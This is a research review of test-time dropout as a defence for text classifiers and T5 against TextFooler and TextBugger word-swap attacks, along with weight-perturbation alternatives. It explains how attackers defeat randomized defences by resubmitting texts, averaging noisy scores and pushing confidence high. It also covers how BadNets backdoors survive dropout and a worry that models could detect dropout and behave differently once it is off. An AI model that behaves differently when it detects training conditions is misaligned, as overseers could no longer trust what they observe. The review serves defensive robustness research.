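In the static transfer attack, the attacker searches with dropout off. TextFooler fooled the noise-free copy of fine-tuned BERT on 47.5% of the reviews, and 46.6% of the texts that fooled this copy also fooled the dropout model. The attack therefore worked on about 22% of the reviews.

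When the attacker searched on the noisy model, 12% of attacks worked twice. Searching on a noise-free copy nearly doubled that rate, and it gave the attacker better results in every setting. The gap was widest with prefix-tuning, at 44% for the noise-free copy against 13% for the noisy model. So an attacker who has the parameters has little reason to leave dropout on while developing the attack.

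Still, more than half of the adversarial texts failed to fool the model with dropout on, which is surprising. If dropout scattered the model's score evenly around its noise-free value, any text that fooled the noise-free model would fool the dropout model at least half the time. The lower rate suggests that dropout tends to push the scores of these texts back towards the correct label.

The attack may find small gaps specific to one exact network that most random variants of it don't share. Another experiment by Shen and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained two models on the same Amazon data, and 41% of the TextFooler texts made on one fooled the other. By this measure, a random draw of dropout disrupted the attack nearly as much as switching to a separately trained model.

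The protection was weakest for texts that fooled the copy with high confidence. Shen and colleagues pooled the texts from all three attacks and sorted them by how confident the noise-free model was in its wrong answer. These are the percentages that also fooled the dropout model, for the lowest and highest bands:

| BERT model | Confidence below 65% | Confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 31 | 68 |
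| Prefix-tuned | 45 | 89 |
| Prompt-tuned | 42 | 90 |

An attacker with a copy of the classifier could therefore keep editing a text until the copy was at least 95% confident in the wrong label, instead of stopping at 60%. Fewer texts would reach 95%, and those that did might need more changes, but dropout would stop far fewer of them.

### A planted backdoor survives

Shen and colleagues found that dropout did not protect BERT against BadNets, a backdoor attack. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds examples containing a trigger, such as an unusual word, to the training data and gives them all a chosen label. The model learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. Without a defence, the attack on BERT worked 100% of the time.

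This makes sense if dropout works by disrupting fragile errors. A word-substitution attack exploits a mistake the model happens to make, whereas a backdoor is something the model has learned from many examples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *PSBD* that backdoors in image classifiers can withstand dropout better than the models' ordinary knowledge does. At certain dropout rates, the predicted labels of clean images changed about 80% of the time, while those of images with the trigger hardly changed. On small colour photos, nearly all the clean images whose labels changed were given the attacker's chosen label.

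Turning up the dropout rate could ruin a model's normal predictions before it removed a backdoor. Li and colleagues instead use this difference in sensitivity to look for poisoned training images. They run the model with dropout on and off, and flag images whose predictions barely change.

### Has anyone repeated the test on newer models?

No one seems to have repeated these attacks on a newer language model with dropout left on, though the attacks are still in use. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), for example, tests a different defence against the same three attacks.

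*Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026) is the closest newer experiment. It left dropout on in 19 models, but measured performance only on unaltered text, not under attack. The models were older types, such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and the largest had about 355 million parameters. At the 10% rate that Shen and colleagues used, 10 of the 19 were less accurate than with dropout off, so the steady clean accuracy in Shen and colleagues' experiments may not carry over to every model.

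Work on newer chat models has used other kinds of noise. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports experiments that add noise to the prompts, embeddings or hidden states of Llama, Vicuna and Qwen models. It starts from a similar idea, that a successful jailbreak is fragile and the right disturbance can make it fail.

Shen and colleagues' set-up would also be hard to copy exactly on a large modern model. They suggest that dropout preserved accuracy because the model had been trained with it, but developers now generally pretrain large language models without dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, explain that these models are typically trained on their data only once, so they have little chance to overfit. In their experiments, models with up to 1.4 billion parameters did better when pretraining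 used no dropout. Such a model would first run with dropout at test time, unless the developer added it during fine-tuning.

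## Does test-time dropout survive an attacker who tries again?

Test-time dropout usually fails against an attacker who can submit the same text repeatedly. Shen and colleagues took texts that fooled a fine-tuned BERT model with dropout off and submitted them to the same model with dropout on. On a single submission, 46.6% of the texts still fooled the model, and 93.2% fooled it at least once in ten submissions.

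An attacker can also average out the noise while still editing a text. Defenders can counter both tactics, but most countermeasures remove some of the randomness that made dropout useful.

### Ten tries at the same text

The model draws a new dropout mask for every submission, so the results are independent. Suppose a text fools the model with probability *q* on each pass. The model gets *k* submissions in a row right with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

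1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

Even a text that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries, and a 96% chance in thirty.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Repeating a query gains nothing against a model without randomness, because the output is the same each time. The attacker needs only the model's labels, not its confidence scores.

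Shen and colleagues tested this with texts that TextFooler had developed on a noise-free copy of each model. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column shows the formula's result if *q* equals the one-try rate for every text.

| Model and texts | One try | Ten tries | Ten tries if all texts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, Amazon | 46.6 | 93.2 | 99.8 |
| Prefix-tuned BERT, Amazon | 56.2 | 98.9 | over 99.9 |
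| Prompt-tuned BERT, Amazon | 47.7 | 79.8 | 99.8 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Enron | 39.2 | 68.2 | 99.3 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Twitter | 69.6 | 99.0 | over 99.9 |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, so the texts can't all be equally likely to fool the model. A minority almost never fool it with dropout on. For fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews, both measured rates fit a simple mix in which 7% of the texts never fool the model and the rest fool it half the time. If that is roughly right, three tries would succeed for about 82% of the texts. For Enron emails, the same kind of mix puts the share that never fool the model at about a third.

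These percentages cover only texts that had already fooled the noise-free copy. Of all the Amazon reviews TextFooler attacked, ten tries succeeded on about 44%, close to the 47.5% without dropout. On Twitter the two figures are 41% and 42%. Dropout still helped somewhat on Enron, where ten tries succeeded on 30%, compared with 44% without dropout.

Nguyen and colleagues would not count most of this as success. They say an attack on a randomized model succeeds only if the model's average output is wrong, so a text that works one time in ten does not count. That standard makes sense if the attacker needs a text to work reliably, but it is too lenient on a toxic-comment filter, where someone whose comment is blocked can post it again.

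### Attacked texts are unstable, clean ones are not

Shen and colleagues ran each text 100 times with dropout on and measured how much the model's confidence varied. For fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews, the standard deviation averaged 0.374 on attacked texts and 0.029 on clean ones. The largest possible value is 0.5, which occurs when a text scores 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. So on many attacked texts, the model must have alternated between being confidently right and confidently wrong. The other settings showed the same pattern, but it was weaker with prompt-tuning, where the average was 0.187 on attacked texts and 0.095 on clean ones.

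Random damage to a text does much less harm than an attack. The dropout model kept about 83% of the original model's robustness in the earlier test, where one error on 500 noisy copies of a review counted as failure. By the formula above, a review with an error rate of 0.1% per pass would fail that test 39% of the time, and one with an error rate of 1% would almost always fail. Most of the reviews that passed must therefore have been very stable. But the model's robustness fell quickly when the noise was stronger or affected more of the tokens.

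### Averaging out the noise

An attacker who can see scores can submit each candidate text several times and average the readings. Averaging *k* readings reduces the standard deviation from *σ* to *σ*/√*k*, so four readings halve the noise and a hundred cut it to a tenth.

In the earlier example, noise of 0.03 made the attacker rank two words in the wrong order 12% of the time. Averaging four readings for each word reduces that to about 1%. Against fine-tuned BERT without dropout, TextFooler used an average of 379 queries per Amazon review. If four readings per step restored the noise-free search, TextFooler would need about 1,500 queries per review, twice the 745 it used against dropout without averaging.

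Noise of 0.03 is realistic for the start of an attack, when the text is still nearly clean. Near the end it can be 0.374, and the attacker would have to average about 155 readings to bring that down to 0.03. But by then the attacker needs less precision, because a text with such unstable scores will often fool the model anyway.

No one seems to have tried to overcome dropout in a text classifier by averaging repeated readings of its output. The closest evidence is from images. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) attacked a model defended by Nguyen and colleagues' method of adding noise to the hidden layers. A random-search attack succeeded 58.9% of the time with one reading per step, 66.8% with five and 71.6% with ten. In a separate run with 25 readings, it succeeded 84.9% of the time.

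The attacker's larger query limit may explain much of the early gain. The attack with ten readings per step could use up to 10,000 queries, ten times as many as the attack with one. In another of their experiments, the same attack with 10,000 queries and no averaging succeeded 70.9% of the time, almost the same as with ten readings. So up to ten readings, averaging helped about as much as using the extra queries for a longer search.

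### Does randomness only hide the weakness?

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes the best-known objection to random defences. It argues that randomness can make a model look robust by giving the attacker a misleading gradient, even though inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows about the defence can average the gradient over several random draws and follow that average.

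They tried this on stochastic activation pruning, a close relative of dropout that keeps large units more often than small ones. Its inventors had tested it only against a single-step attack. Averaging ten gradients at each of many steps cut the defended network's accuracy on small colour photos to 9%, and to 0% when the attacker could change each pixel about twice as much. With the larger changes, accuracy stayed below 10% even when an attack counted only if the model got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Most of these images therefore fooled nearly every version of the network, so the attacker didn't need to get lucky with which units were dropped.

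Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of those completely and the other partly. They also listed warning signs, such as a one-step attack doing better than one with many steps. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still depend on hidden gradients.

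Shen and colleagues reply that this work was mostly about images. They add that text is discrete, so even an attacker who recovers a good gradient has trouble turning it into words. This argument has some merit. *SEP-Attack* (2026) also notes that methods for building transfer attacks on images don't apply directly to text, partly because text is discrete.

However, attackers can still use gradients on text. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) gives every possible token at each position a probability, which the attacker can adjust in tiny steps by following the gradient. The attacker then samples real texts from these probabilities. The sampled texts also worked against other models, and the attacker needed to see only the labels those models output. An attacker using this method could also average the gradient over many dropout masks.

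The reply also misses the simpler attacks. TextFooler works on discrete text without any gradient, and an attacker can average its scores just as easily. Resubmitting a text doesn't even require scores. Shen and colleagues' own ten-try results show how well that works, and they conclude from them that dropout is too random to be a practical defence. (They were proposing a rival method, but the numbers support them.)

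### Voting over many masks

The defender can also average, by running the model on the text under many dropout masks and taking a majority vote of its outputs.

If a text fools 30% of passes, a vote over 11 passes is wrong about 8% of the time, and a vote over 101 is almost never wrong. If a text fools 60% of passes, voting makes things worse, with an error rate of 75% over 11 passes and 98% over 101. Voting therefore helps only with texts that fool fewer than half of passes. Shen and colleagues' figures don't show how many of their texts do.

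Voting also multiplies the computation by the number of passes, and if the defender returns averaged scores, the attacker gets less noisy scores without having to average repeated queries. An attacker can still sometimes succeed by resubmitting the same input. When Lucas and colleagues tested an image defence that takes a vote over 100 noisy copies of each image, its accuracy fell as the attacker resubmitted the same images. Some votes are close enough for a new set of copies to change the result.

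### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A cheaper kind of vote stops early when the answer is clear. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DDDM*, borrowed the idea from a model of how brains make decisions from noisy signals, the drift-diffusion model. Their Dropout-based Drift-Diffusion Model works like this:

1. It runs the input with a random dropout mask and notes how the network ranks the labels.
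2. It uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each label, based on how often that ranking occurred for each label in clean training data.
3. It stops when one label reaches 99%. If none has after 25 passes, it picks the most probable.

Suppose the network ranks the right label first in 90% of passes on clean reviews. One pass in favour of "positive" makes that label 90% likely, two make it 98.8% likely and three make it 99.9% likely, so an easy review takes three passes. On a harder review, votes for different labels cancel out and the process continues until one label is three votes ahead. A text that fools the network in 30% of passes would get the wrong label about 7% of the time.

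The researchers used TextBugger to attack an older type of network on IMDB film reviews. Accuracy under attack was 1.7% with no defence, 22.1% with test-time dropout alone and 86.75% with evidence accumulation. Clean accuracy rose from 88.4% to 89.4%.

But accumulation alone can hardly explain the jump from 22.1% to 86.75%. If the average pass on these texts was right only 22.1% of the time, then at most 44% of the texts could have been right in at least half their passes, and voting can't reliably correct the rest. Most likely, the 22.1% comes from live attacks on the dropout model, which stop at the first error, while the 86.75% comes from running the finished texts again with new masks. Shen and colleagues found that most texts that fool a dropout model once fail to fool it the second time anyway.

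The method also helped much less on colour photos. Under a many-step gradient attack, with the dropout rates that worked best overall, accuracy was 35.9% with dropout alone and 36.8% with accumulation. Chen and colleagues report no attack designed to beat the accumulator, such as a search for texts that cause errors under most dropout masks.

### Fixing the mask

The defender could instead use the same mask for every input, which would make resubmission and averaging pointless. But the model would then be an ordinary network with some units missing, and TextFooler would get exact scores from it.

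Lucas and colleagues found that fixing the randomness did little harm to two of the three image defences they tested. The third adds noise to an image and then cleans it up. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. All three defences do something besides adding noise, such as voting or cleaning the image. Plain dropout has no such step, so a single fixed mask would probably leave little protection.

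A compromise is to compute the mask from the text and a secret key. The same text would then always get the same mask, but each edited version would get a new one, so the attacker's word rankings would still be noisy. However, the attacker can get a new mask by making a harmless change, such as adding a comma. The software could ignore punctuation and spacing when it computes the mask, but it can't ignore every change that preserves the meaning. An attacker could also average the scores of many such variants.

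### Limiting the tries

Defenders can also watch for attackers who send many similar texts. Shen and colleagues suggest that their defence, dynamic attention, would make such attacks easier to spot because it forces an attacker to send more queries. The same should be true of dropout, which also raised the number of queries in their tests. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) note in *Dashed Line Defense* that such detection limits how many queries an attacker can send.

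This works best against averaging, which can take thousands of queries about one text. It is less useful against an attacker who develops the text on a local copy and tries it on the real target only a few times. On the simple mix that fits the Amazon results, even a limit of three tries would let about 82% of those texts through. The attacker could also spread the tries over several accounts. A detector has to store and compare past queries, and it may flag innocent users, since newsletters and form letters are also nearly identical.

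### How researchers test such defences now

In their 2026 work on defences against score-based attacks, Dashtbani and colleagues assume a more persistent attacker than Shen and colleagues did. The attacker in their tests knows how the defence works but not the random draws, can submit the same input repeatedly, and usually has 10,000 queries.

Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence multiplies all the model's raw scores by one random positive number. This changes the confidence but never the order of the labels, so resubmitting an input can't change its label. An attacker can still weaken the defence by averaging repeated readings. With the widest range of random numbers, attack success on small colour photos rose from 36.3% with one reading per step to 42.5% with ten and 73.2% with 100. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that enough repeated queries could cancel the randomness.

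Javeri and colleagues use no randomness, so the attacker has no noise to average out. Their defence also keeps the model's label, but adjusts the scores to lead the attacker in the wrong direction. Users therefore get distorted confidence scores.

But removing the randomness doesn't make a defence safe. Fu and colleagues studied an older defence that distorts scores in a fixed pattern, so that progress sometimes looks like failure. They had the attacker reverse direction whenever the search got stuck, and accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues used nearly the same method against this defence, and attack success rose from 45.8% to 81.4%.

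All these experiments used images. Shen and colleagues did design two attacks to get round their own defence, but these manipulated attention rather than averaging over dropout masks. A comparable test of dropout on text would run the model several times on each TextFooler candidate, allow the attack 10,000 queries, and score each finished text by the share of new dropout masks under which it fools the model.

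## What does dropout cost on clean text, and does it belong in the encoder or the decoder?

Leaving dropout on at test time usually does little harm to a text classifier's accuracy on clean text, but it changes generated text a great deal. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT labelled clean reviews as accurately with dropout as without it. Leaving dropout on in T5's encoder changed its translations and summaries of clean texts considerably. On attacked texts, dropout in the encoder made T5's output worse, and adding dropout to the decoder made it even worse.

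The cost may be different in current language models, most of which learned without dropout.

### Why generated text is more fragile than a label

A sentiment classifier reduces all its hidden states to one choice. If noise cuts its confidence in "positive" from 95% to 70%, the label stays the same. Translation tolerates much less noise, because it has to get every name, number and verb tense right. Shen and colleagues explain their results by saying that a few words usually decide a label, while generated text depends on all of them.

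A text generator also chooses many tokens in a row. If dropout had an independent 2% chance of changing each token, a 25-token sentence would come out unchanged only 60% of the time (0.98²⁵). In practice the choices aren't independent, because each token depends on the ones before it, so one early change can alter the rest of the sentence.

T5's encoder processes the source text once, so dropout there gives the decoder a single noisy representation to use for the whole output. Dropout in the decoder adds new noise at every step, because the decoder runs again for each token it generates.

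### What dropout did to T5's output

Shen and colleagues used the base version of T5 to translate TED talks from English into French and German and to write headlines for news articles. They left dropout on in the encoder only, at 10%. They adapted TextBugger and TextFooler to make T5's output as different as possible from its output on the clean text, rather than to flip a label. The attacks ran on a copy of T5 without dropout, so this was a static transfer attack.

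The measure was BLEU, which compares an output with a reference text. It calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. The score is lowered if the output is shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "The committee will publish its report on Monday" and the output has "release" instead of "publish". Seven of the eight words match, as do five of the seven pairs, three of the six triples and one of the five runs of four. The score is

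(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^¼ = 0.5

So a single harmless synonym can halve the BLEU score of a short sentence.

The choice of reference matters even more, because Shen and colleagues used T5's own output on the clean text with dropout off. T5 without dropout therefore scores 1.00 on clean text, and a lower score shows that the output changed, not necessarily that it got worse. Comparing the output with the human translations in the TED collection would have been a better test of quality, but Shen and colleagues don't report doing this.

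These are the BLEU scores. The last two columns show attacked texts, without dropout and then with it:

| Task | Clean text, with dropout | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.62 | 0.47 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.39 |
| English to German | 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.28 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Headlines | 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.48 |

For headlines, dropout alone changed the output for clean articles about as much as TextBugger's edits did with dropout off (scores of 0.61 and 0.62). Dropout therefore had almost no room to improve the score under attack, because even cancelling the attack completely would have left it at about 0.61. Translation left much more room. In the German translation task, the model with dropout scored 0.65 on clean text and the undefended model scored 0.39 under TextBugger, but adding dropout lowered the score under attack to 0.28.

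When TextBugger attacks a text, its French translation ends up further from the original translation with dropout than without it. The attack seems to do less extra damage when dropout is on, lowering the French score by 0.22 rather than 0.53, but this isn't protection, because the output had already moved a long way from the reference before the attack began.

Unfamiliarity with dropout can't explain these results either. Liu and colleagues note that T5's developers trained it with 10% dropout, the same rate Shen and colleagues used. A more likely explanation is that dropout and the attack damage the same kind of detail. Shen and colleagues noticed that attacks on text generation tended to change verb tenses and adverbs, not the main content words. A classifier can ignore such changes, but a translation model has to reproduce them while dropout makes the rest of the sentence harder to read.

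### Encoder only, or both?

Shen and colleagues also ran the attacked texts through T5 with dropout in both the encoder and the decoder:

| Task | TextBugger, encoder only | TextBugger, both | TextFooler, encoder only | TextFooler, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.370 | 0.341 | 0.397 | 0.326 |
| English to German | 0.318 | 0.253 | 0.329 | 0.239 |
| Headlines | 0.535 | 0.413 | 0.530 | 0.420 |

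Applying dropout to the decoder as well as the encoder lowered all six scores by 0.03 to 0.12. The paper's own defence, dynamic attention, also did worse in all six comparisons when extended to the decoder, so the problem isn't specific to dropout.

The encoder-only scores here differ slightly from those in the first table, even though the setting is the same. Random dropout masks can't be the only reason, because some scores without dropout differ too. For headlines under TextFooler, the undefended model scored 0.53 in one set of results and 0.63 in the other. The attacked texts were probably different, so it's safer to compare scores within each table. The smallest drop, 0.03 for French under TextBugger, could be partly due to chance.

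Shen and colleagues never tried dropout in the decoder alone, so their experiment doesn't show that the decoder is more sensitive. Using dropout in both parts adds more noise overall, and perhaps any extra noise would have lowered the scores by a similar amount. A decoder-only run would help separate the two explanations. They also made this comparison only on attacked text, so the effect of decoder dropout on clean-text scores is unknown.

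In the T5 tests, dropout did less harm in the encoder than in the decoder, but the model did better with no dropout than with either. The advice to use dropout in the encoder is also hard to apply to most current chat models, which, like GPT-2, have no separate encoder. The nearest equivalent would be to use dropout while the model processes the prompt and turn it off while the model generates its response.

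### Some small classifiers lose a lot

Caiado and Hahsler's experiment with 19 older models shows how much the accuracy lost to dropout on clean text can vary, even for classification. They fine-tuned each model on two true-or-false tasks. In the first, the model decides whether the answer given to a question is right. In the second, it decides whether a possible next event is how an everyday scene really continues. Half the items in each task are true, so guessing gets 50%.

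They then ran each model 100 times on 200 test items under five settings. Besides varying dropout in attention, they varied it in the feed-forward networks, the small networks that follow attention in each layer. The average accuracy of the 19 models, in per cent, was:

| Attention dropout | Feed-forward dropout | Question task | Scene task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80.4 | 50.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 79.2 | 49.2 |
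| 60% | 10% | 58.8 | 47.9 |
| 10% | 60% | 53.8 | 49.4 |
| 60% | 60% | 53.3 | 49.7 |

On the question task, 10% dropout lowered scores by about a point on average, while 60% dropout in both places left the models barely better than guessing. High dropout did somewhat more harm in the feed-forward networks than in attention.

Caiado and Hahsler call the first task memory and the second reasoning, but their results don't support their conclusion that reasoning withstands dropout much better. The models were already guessing on the second task with dropout off, so they had no accuracy above chance to lose. The first task also isn't a pure test of memory. Its wrong answers come from other questions, so a model can often reject one because it is the wrong kind of answer, such as a date in reply to a question about a person.

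The small average loss at 10% also hides large differences between models. These five lost the most overall accuracy:

| Model | No dropout | 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, already tuned for question answering | 73.5 | 49.7 |
| ALBERT | 64.0 | 48.9 |
| DeBERTa v3 base | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| ELECTRA | 73.5 | 67.3 |
| SpanBERT | 74.5 | 70.1 |

The five models with the biggest losses are all encoder models like BERT, but this could be chance. Encoder models make up 14 of the 19 tested, so they would have all five of the biggest losses about one time in six even if losses had nothing to do with design. Size doesn't explain the pattern either. The smaller version of DeBERTa v3 had the highest accuracy of any model with 10% dropout, at 79.6%.

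Caiado and Hahsler suggest that specialised models are more brittle, since the RoBERTa model had already learned to answer questions of this kind. That is possible, but the first two results look odd. Both models did no better than guessing at an ordinary training rate, and their accuracy varied between runs about as much as coin tosses would over 200 items. ALBERT's accuracy also varied slightly with dropout supposedly off, when every run should have been identical. A fault in the set-up may explain part of the lost accuracy.

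These two models strongly affect the overall result. The other 17 were on average a bit under a point more accurate with 10% dropout than without it. The typical accuracy loss at 10% therefore seems to be close to zero, but a particular model could lose a lot. Anyone considering test-time dropout would have to measure the loss on their own model first.

### Do developers still train with dropout?

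Most language models don't use dropout, at least in pretraining. Liu and colleagues point out that the reports on open models such as LLaMA don't mention it. In their own experiments, models trained with dropout for only the first 35% of pretraining still did worse than models trained without it.

More recent work mostly fits this trend:

- NVIDIA used no dropout in a model with 31.6 billion parameters, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).
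- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that small transformers and an older type of network both did considerably better without it.
- *m3BERT* (2026) describes a modernised BERT without dropout on the hidden states between layers. The reasons given are that removing it keeps performance the same and speeds up training.

The main exception is MAI-Base-1, which Microsoft AI (2026) trained on 30 trillion tokens with 15% dropout on each layer's output. The company says that such a high rate isn't standard practice as far as it knows, but that it improved results in smaller trial runs. It also worked well alongside weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small.

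Repeated data may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' case against dropout applies to models that train on their data only once, but MAI-Base-1 went through its code data, which was more than half of the total, 2.2 times on average and its mathematics data 5.3 times. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) made the same distinction on a much smaller scale. It used 10% attention dropout for models that went through their data ten times and none for larger models that went through it once.

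Fine-tuning also often repeats a small dataset several times. Liu and colleagues used dropout when fine-tuning all their BERT models, including those pretrained without it.

### Switching it on in a model that never trained with it

Switching dropout on later can do harm, even though dropout leaves the average value of each hidden unit unchanged. Modern language models normalise their hidden states before each step, and after normalisation the averages no longer match those without dropout. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this difference.

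Normalisation divides a hidden state by its typical size, which is the square root of the average squared value of its units. Dropout raises that average square, because the surviving units grow. The model therefore divides by a larger number, and every value shrinks. For a dropout rate *p*, the average shrinks by a factor of about

1 / √(1 + *κp*/(1 − *p*))

Here *κ* is the average square of the part that dropout affects, divided by the average square of the whole hidden state. If *κ* is 0.5, values shrink by about 3% at a dropout rate of 10% and by 18% at 50%. The formula covers only dropout in the immediately preceding layer, so the total effect in a deep model could be larger.

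Vasylenko and colleagues were concerned that a model trained with dropout learns with smaller values than it later runs with. A model trained without dropout and then run with it would have the opposite problem. Using the same dropout rate in training and at run time, as Shen and colleagues did, avoids the mismatch.

The position of dropout within each layer therefore matters too. Dropout usually comes before normalisation, but Vasylenko and colleagues recommend putting it after, just before the model multiplies the values by its next set of weights. This keeps the averages exactly right, though the values still vary more than they would without dropout. A modified version that rescales and shifts the values also removes most of the extra variation.

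Vasylenko and colleagues also showed that training-time dropout can have benefits on clean text. They took SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, changed its attention slightly and trained it on another billion tokens with dropout. The model could then find, without errors, a fact hidden in texts 64 times longer than any it had seen in that training. A developer could perhaps use a similar short course of training to adapt an existing model to dropout before using it with dropout left on. The researchers didn't try this, since they switched dropout off for testing, and they didn't test any attacks.

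Current models can tolerate a lot of dropout on a very easy task. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models of 8 to 36 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Their developers' reports describe no dropout in training. Fornasiere and colleagues showed each model two sentences, applied dropout to one of them in every layer, and asked a simple question, such as which sentence was about animals. Accuracy stayed above 95% up to dropout rates of 46% for the most sensitive models and 86% for the least sensitive.

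This doesn't contradict the T5 results, because the task was much easier. Dropout affected one sentence of the prompt, not the question or the answer, and the model only had to choose between A and B. A sentence can lose most of its detail and still be recognisably about animals. The experiment resembles using dropout only while a chat model processes its prompt, but it doesn't show whether the model could still translate or summarise the disturbed sentence.

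The models could also detect the dropout. Fornasiere and colleagues applied it to one of two sentences and asked each model which one. At high enough dropout rates, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. At the usual rate of 10%, however, six of the eight did no better than chance, which suggests that this rate disturbs these models only slightly.

Fornasiere and colleagues worry that a model trained with dropout could learn to recognise it as a sign of training and behave differently when it is turned off. Leaving dropout on at the same rate in normal use would remove that clue, but the model would then have to generate all its answers under dropout. Their experiments don't measure how much this would reduce the quality of longer answers, since the models never generated more than a single token.

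## How does hidden-state dropout compare with perturbing the weights?

There is better evidence for weight perturbation than for training-time dropout as a defence against word swaps, but only when the weight changes are deliberately harmful and training also perturbs the word embeddings. *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that this combination raised a BERT model's accuracy under TextFooler from 8.5% to 36.0% on IMDB film reviews. Random weight changes look much weaker, and dropout is a kind of random weight change.

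### Dropout as weight noise

A layer multiplies the hidden state *h* by a weight matrix *W*. Column *i* of *W* holds the weights that multiply unit *i*, so setting that unit to zero has the same effect as setting the column to zero.

Suppose *W* has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and *h* is (4, 5). Without dropout, the output is (2 × 4 + 1 × 5, 0 × 4 + 3 × 5), or (13, 15). Now suppose dropout at a rate of 50% removes the first unit and doubles the second. The hidden state becomes (0, 10) and the output becomes (10, 30). Keeping *h* at (4, 5) and changing the rows of *W* to (0, 2) and (0, 6) gives the same output.

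Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, write the random weight matrix as *W* = *M* · diag(*z*), where *M* is the learned matrix and *z* contains random zeros and ones, with one entry for each column of *M*. On this view, a network with dropout is a family of networks with different weights, and the spread of their answers shows how uncertain the model is.

Dropout is a restricted kind of weight noise. In a 768-by-768 matrix, dropout randomly keeps or drops each of the 768 columns as a whole, while general weight noise changes all 589,824 weights separately. Ordinary dropout also draws a new mask for each token, so each token passes through its own version of the weights, whereas a change to the weights themselves applies to every token.

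Dropout is also a much larger change than adversarial weight perturbation, which typically changes a matrix by 1% or less of its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Dropout at a rate of 10% typically changes the matrix by a third of its length, the same proportion as for a single unit, and 50% dropout changes it by its whole length.

### One noise sample for a whole batch

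Random weight perturbation adds a random matrix Δ*W* to the weights at each training step. The noise can be Gaussian and proportional to each weight, or it can set individual weights to zero, a method known as DropConnect.

Training usually averages the gradients from a batch of examples before updating the weights. Dropout can easily give each example its own noise, but giving each example in a batch of 32 its own weight noise would take nearly 19 million random numbers for one 768-by-768 layer. Engineers therefore normally use one sample of weight noise for the whole batch. In *Flipout*, Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) say they think this is the main reason that noise on units is far more common than noise on weights.

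The trouble with sharing is that the noise pushes all the examples' gradients off course together, so averaging does not cancel the errors. Wen and colleagues calculated the variance of the average gradient for a batch of *N* examples:

| Weight noise | Variance of the average gradient |
|---|---|
| Separate for each example | *α*/*N* |
| One sample for the batch | *α*/*N* + (*β* + *γ*)(*N* − 1)/*N* |
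| Flipout | *α*/*N* + *γ*(*N* − 1)/*N* |

Here *α* is the variance of a single example's gradient, while *β* and *γ* measure how much the errors of different examples vary together. Suppose *α* is 100, *β* is 1 and *γ* is close to 0. Sharing the noise then raises the variance only from 10 to 10.9 for a batch of 10, but from 0.1 to 1.1 for a batch of 1,000. In Wen and colleagues' experiments with shared noise, larger batches stopped helping somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples.

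Flipout removes the *β* term by giving each example a different version of the same noise. It draws one noise matrix for the batch, then flips the signs of randomly chosen rows and columns for each example. If the shared noise has rows (0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), flipping the second row could give one example (0.1, −0.2) and (−0.3, −0.4), while flipping the first column could give another (−0.1, −0.2) and (−0.3, 0.4).

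This works if the noise is independent for each weight and symmetric around zero, because every flipped version is then as likely as the original. The versions all share the same noise magnitudes, so they are not fully independent, but *γ* was small enough that this made no visible difference. Flipout takes about twice as much computation as shared noise.

Wen and colleagues also compared weight noise with dropout on clean text, using an older recurrent language model. They measured perplexity, where a score of 75 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 75 equally likely words. Perplexity was 129.0 with no regularisation and 75.4 with the best form of dropout. Zeroing individual weights gave 75.7 with shared noise and 73.2 with Flipout. Weight noise with Flipout had a small advantage over dropout, but the comparison did not include adversarial attacks.

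### Searching for the most harmful change

Adversarial weight perturbation looks for the change to the weights that does the most damage, then trains the model to perform well despite it. With *w* for the weights, *ε* for the change and *L* for the loss, the objective is

min over *w* of [ max over ‖*ε*‖ ≤ *ρ* of *L*(*w* + *ε*) ]

The inner part finds the weight change, of length at most *ρ*, that raises the loss most. The outer part chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

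An exact search would be too slow, so the usual method takes one step along the gradient *g* of the loss:

*ε* = *η*‖*w*‖ · *g*/‖*g*‖

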